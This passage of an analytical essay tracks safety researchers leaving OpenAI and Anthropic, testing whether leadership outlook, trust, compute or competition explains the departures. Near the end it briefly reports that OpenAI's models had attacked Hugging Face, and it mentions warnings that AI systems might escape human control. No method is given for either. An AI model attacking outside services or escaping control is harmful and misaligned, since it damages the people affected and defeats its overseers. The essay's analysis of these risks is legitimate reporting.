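| Dario Amodei | End of 2020 | Vice president of research | Leaders were dishonest | Anthropic | Trust |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | April 2024 | Superalignment; reasoning research | OpenAI alleged leaks | Aschenbrenner: own investment fund; Izmailov: – | Dismissal |
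| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance researcher | Lost confidence in OpenAI's conduct near AGI | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit | Trust |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Chief scientist | "Big new vision" | Own company | Other |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Head of alignment | Priorities, shortage of compute | Anthropic | Resources |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Cofounder, alignment lead | Wanted to focus on alignment | Anthropic | Other |
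| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Head of AGI Readiness | Independence, freedom to publish | Independent policy research | Freedom to speak |
| Lilian Weng | Late 2024 | Head of safety systems | Founding a startup | Thinking Machines Lab | Other |
| Steven Adler | By January 2025 | Safety researcher | Alarm at the race to AGI | Later Guidelight AI Standards | Method |
| Johannes Heidecke | July 2026 | Head of safety systems | Left during a reorganization | – | Other |
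| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | By October 2026 | Safety researchers | OpenAI alleged mishandling of information | – | Dismissal |
| David Robinson | October 2026 | Led launch safety reports | Speed and culture | – | Method |

OpenAI dismissed five of these fifteen people. Of the other ten, two left mainly over trust, two over method, one over resources and one over freedom to speak, while four announced no such grievance. The labels are debatable, since Kokotajlo distrusted OpenAI partly because he feared what AGI would do.

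The departures of Kokotajlo, Adler and Robinson fit a clash of outlook fairly well. A generous count would also include Leike, who disagreed with the leadership's priorities, and Amodei, who in 2019 wanted above all to keep the merge-and-assist clause. That would make five of the fifteen, or half of the ten who left by choice.

But a table like this overrepresents people who explained themselves in public. Goldman names seven other researchers who left in 2024 and gives no statement from any of them. Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". If he is right about all seven, a clash of outlook would account for up to twelve of the seventeen who left by choice. His guess changes the result a lot, but he had already left when most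 of them resigned.

### What the remark predicts

The Decoder suggested that Altman's lack of sympathy with traditional AI safety drove researchers out. If so, most of those who left should hold traditional views on safety. They should tend to join companies whose leaders share those views, and those companies should lose fewer people over safety.

The people in the table differ in their views. Kokotajlo is close to the traditional school, but Korbak and his two colleagues worked on practical ways to monitor current models, and Schulman said OpenAI's leaders were committed to alignment research.

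Amodei, Leike and Schulman all went to Anthropic, the company best known for worrying about AI, though Schulman left in early 2025. Their moves are only weak support for Altman's remark, because engineers of every kind were going there. SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one, Fortune (2025) reported. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, has no comparable reputation for falling out with safety researchers, so Altman's attitude can't be the main reason for the wider movement to Anthropic. SignalFire's researchers expected some of it because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan in August 2026 mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company that had yet to go public.

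Some people have moved the other way. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to lead Preparedness at OpenAI. Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as head of safety systems, was reported that summer to be rejoining OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), she was to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Many safety researchers consider this the most dangerous kind of AI research. Her return a few months after the profile came out suggests that the remark didn't put off everyone who had worked on safety there.

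### Anthropic's own departures

Anthropic is the best test of whether sympathetic leaders keep their safety staff. Its retention is the highest of the four companies, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, noted that it had largely avoided public rebukes like those departing researchers gave OpenAI. Both facts support Altman's remark as an explanation for why safety researchers left OpenAI.

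But Anthropic had other ways to keep people. Fortune reports that it was asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, which presumably screens out some who would later be unhappy. Employees also had a strong reason to stay until the company went public. A lack of public criticism doesn't necessarily mean people were content, either. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic used concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after the outcry over OpenAI's.

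Anthropic's safety staff have left with complaints too. Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) describes Sharma as Anthropic's head of AI safety, while Kevin Meyer's *Mission as Management* describes the job more narrowly, as head of the Safeguards Research Team. In the resignation letter, which Meyer quotes, Sharma wrote that people at Anthropic struggled to "truly let our values govern our actions" and were always under pressure to neglect what was most important. Critics have made much the same complaint about OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders left over safety and trust.

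The same month, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will slow down or add safeguards. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The first version, from September 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety". Unlike traditional safety critics, she thinks the policy always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now.

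Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and was not a safety specialist. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand them well but are "locked in a race to get there first".

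The first half of Coxon's comparison supports The Decoder. He saw a real difference in outlook between the two companies, with OpenAI taking the danger less seriously. But he still left Anthropic after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared it would under pressure.

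Two senior colleagues backed much of what he said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Newton (2026) points out in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Hubinger had been giving such warnings for years, and argues that Anthropic's sense of doom attracts talented people more often than it drives them away. Researchers can evidently think the work might end in disaster and still want to do it, provided they trust the people around them.

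Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It said it supported a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to jointly pace the release of powerful models. That position is compatible with dropping a promise to stop unilaterally, but it doesn't cover what Anthropic would do if other companies refused.

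On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures six days later. The signers include Nate Soares and Gary Marcus, who both criticized Altman in April.

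The statement's signers don't all want the same thing. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside safety researchers. Some signers have also founded other AI companies. So the statement is poor evidence that Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI, but it shows that leaders who use the terms of traditional AI safety can lose the trust of people in that field. Adler, who left OpenAI but didn't join Anthropic, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company wants a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety, and that it remains true to its original vision.

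### Competition as a common cause

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said, speaking for himself, that companies keep building AI they believe could cause human extinction because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic's staff would have had much less reason to sign if Altman's attitude were the root of the problem.

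Competition can explain why safety-minded people become unhappy at every laboratory. But OpenAI and Anthropic both face it, so it is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI loses researchers about three times as fast. Altman's outlook may account for some of that gap, as may distrust of him, the unmet promise of compute, and the shares that Anthropic's staff were waiting to sell. The turnover figures cover researchers and engineers in general, so they can't separate these causes or show how many people left over safety.

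Competition also changes how companies behave even when their leaders stay the same. In early September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards on its newest models, while OpenAI was limiting the release of Astra and warning that AI systems might escape human control. Anthropic was about to publish its investor prospectus, and OpenAI's models had just attacked Hugging Face. For a few weeks, OpenAI sounded more cautious than Anthropic, even though Altman had distanced himself from traditional AI safety and Anthropic was founded by people who had left OpenAI.
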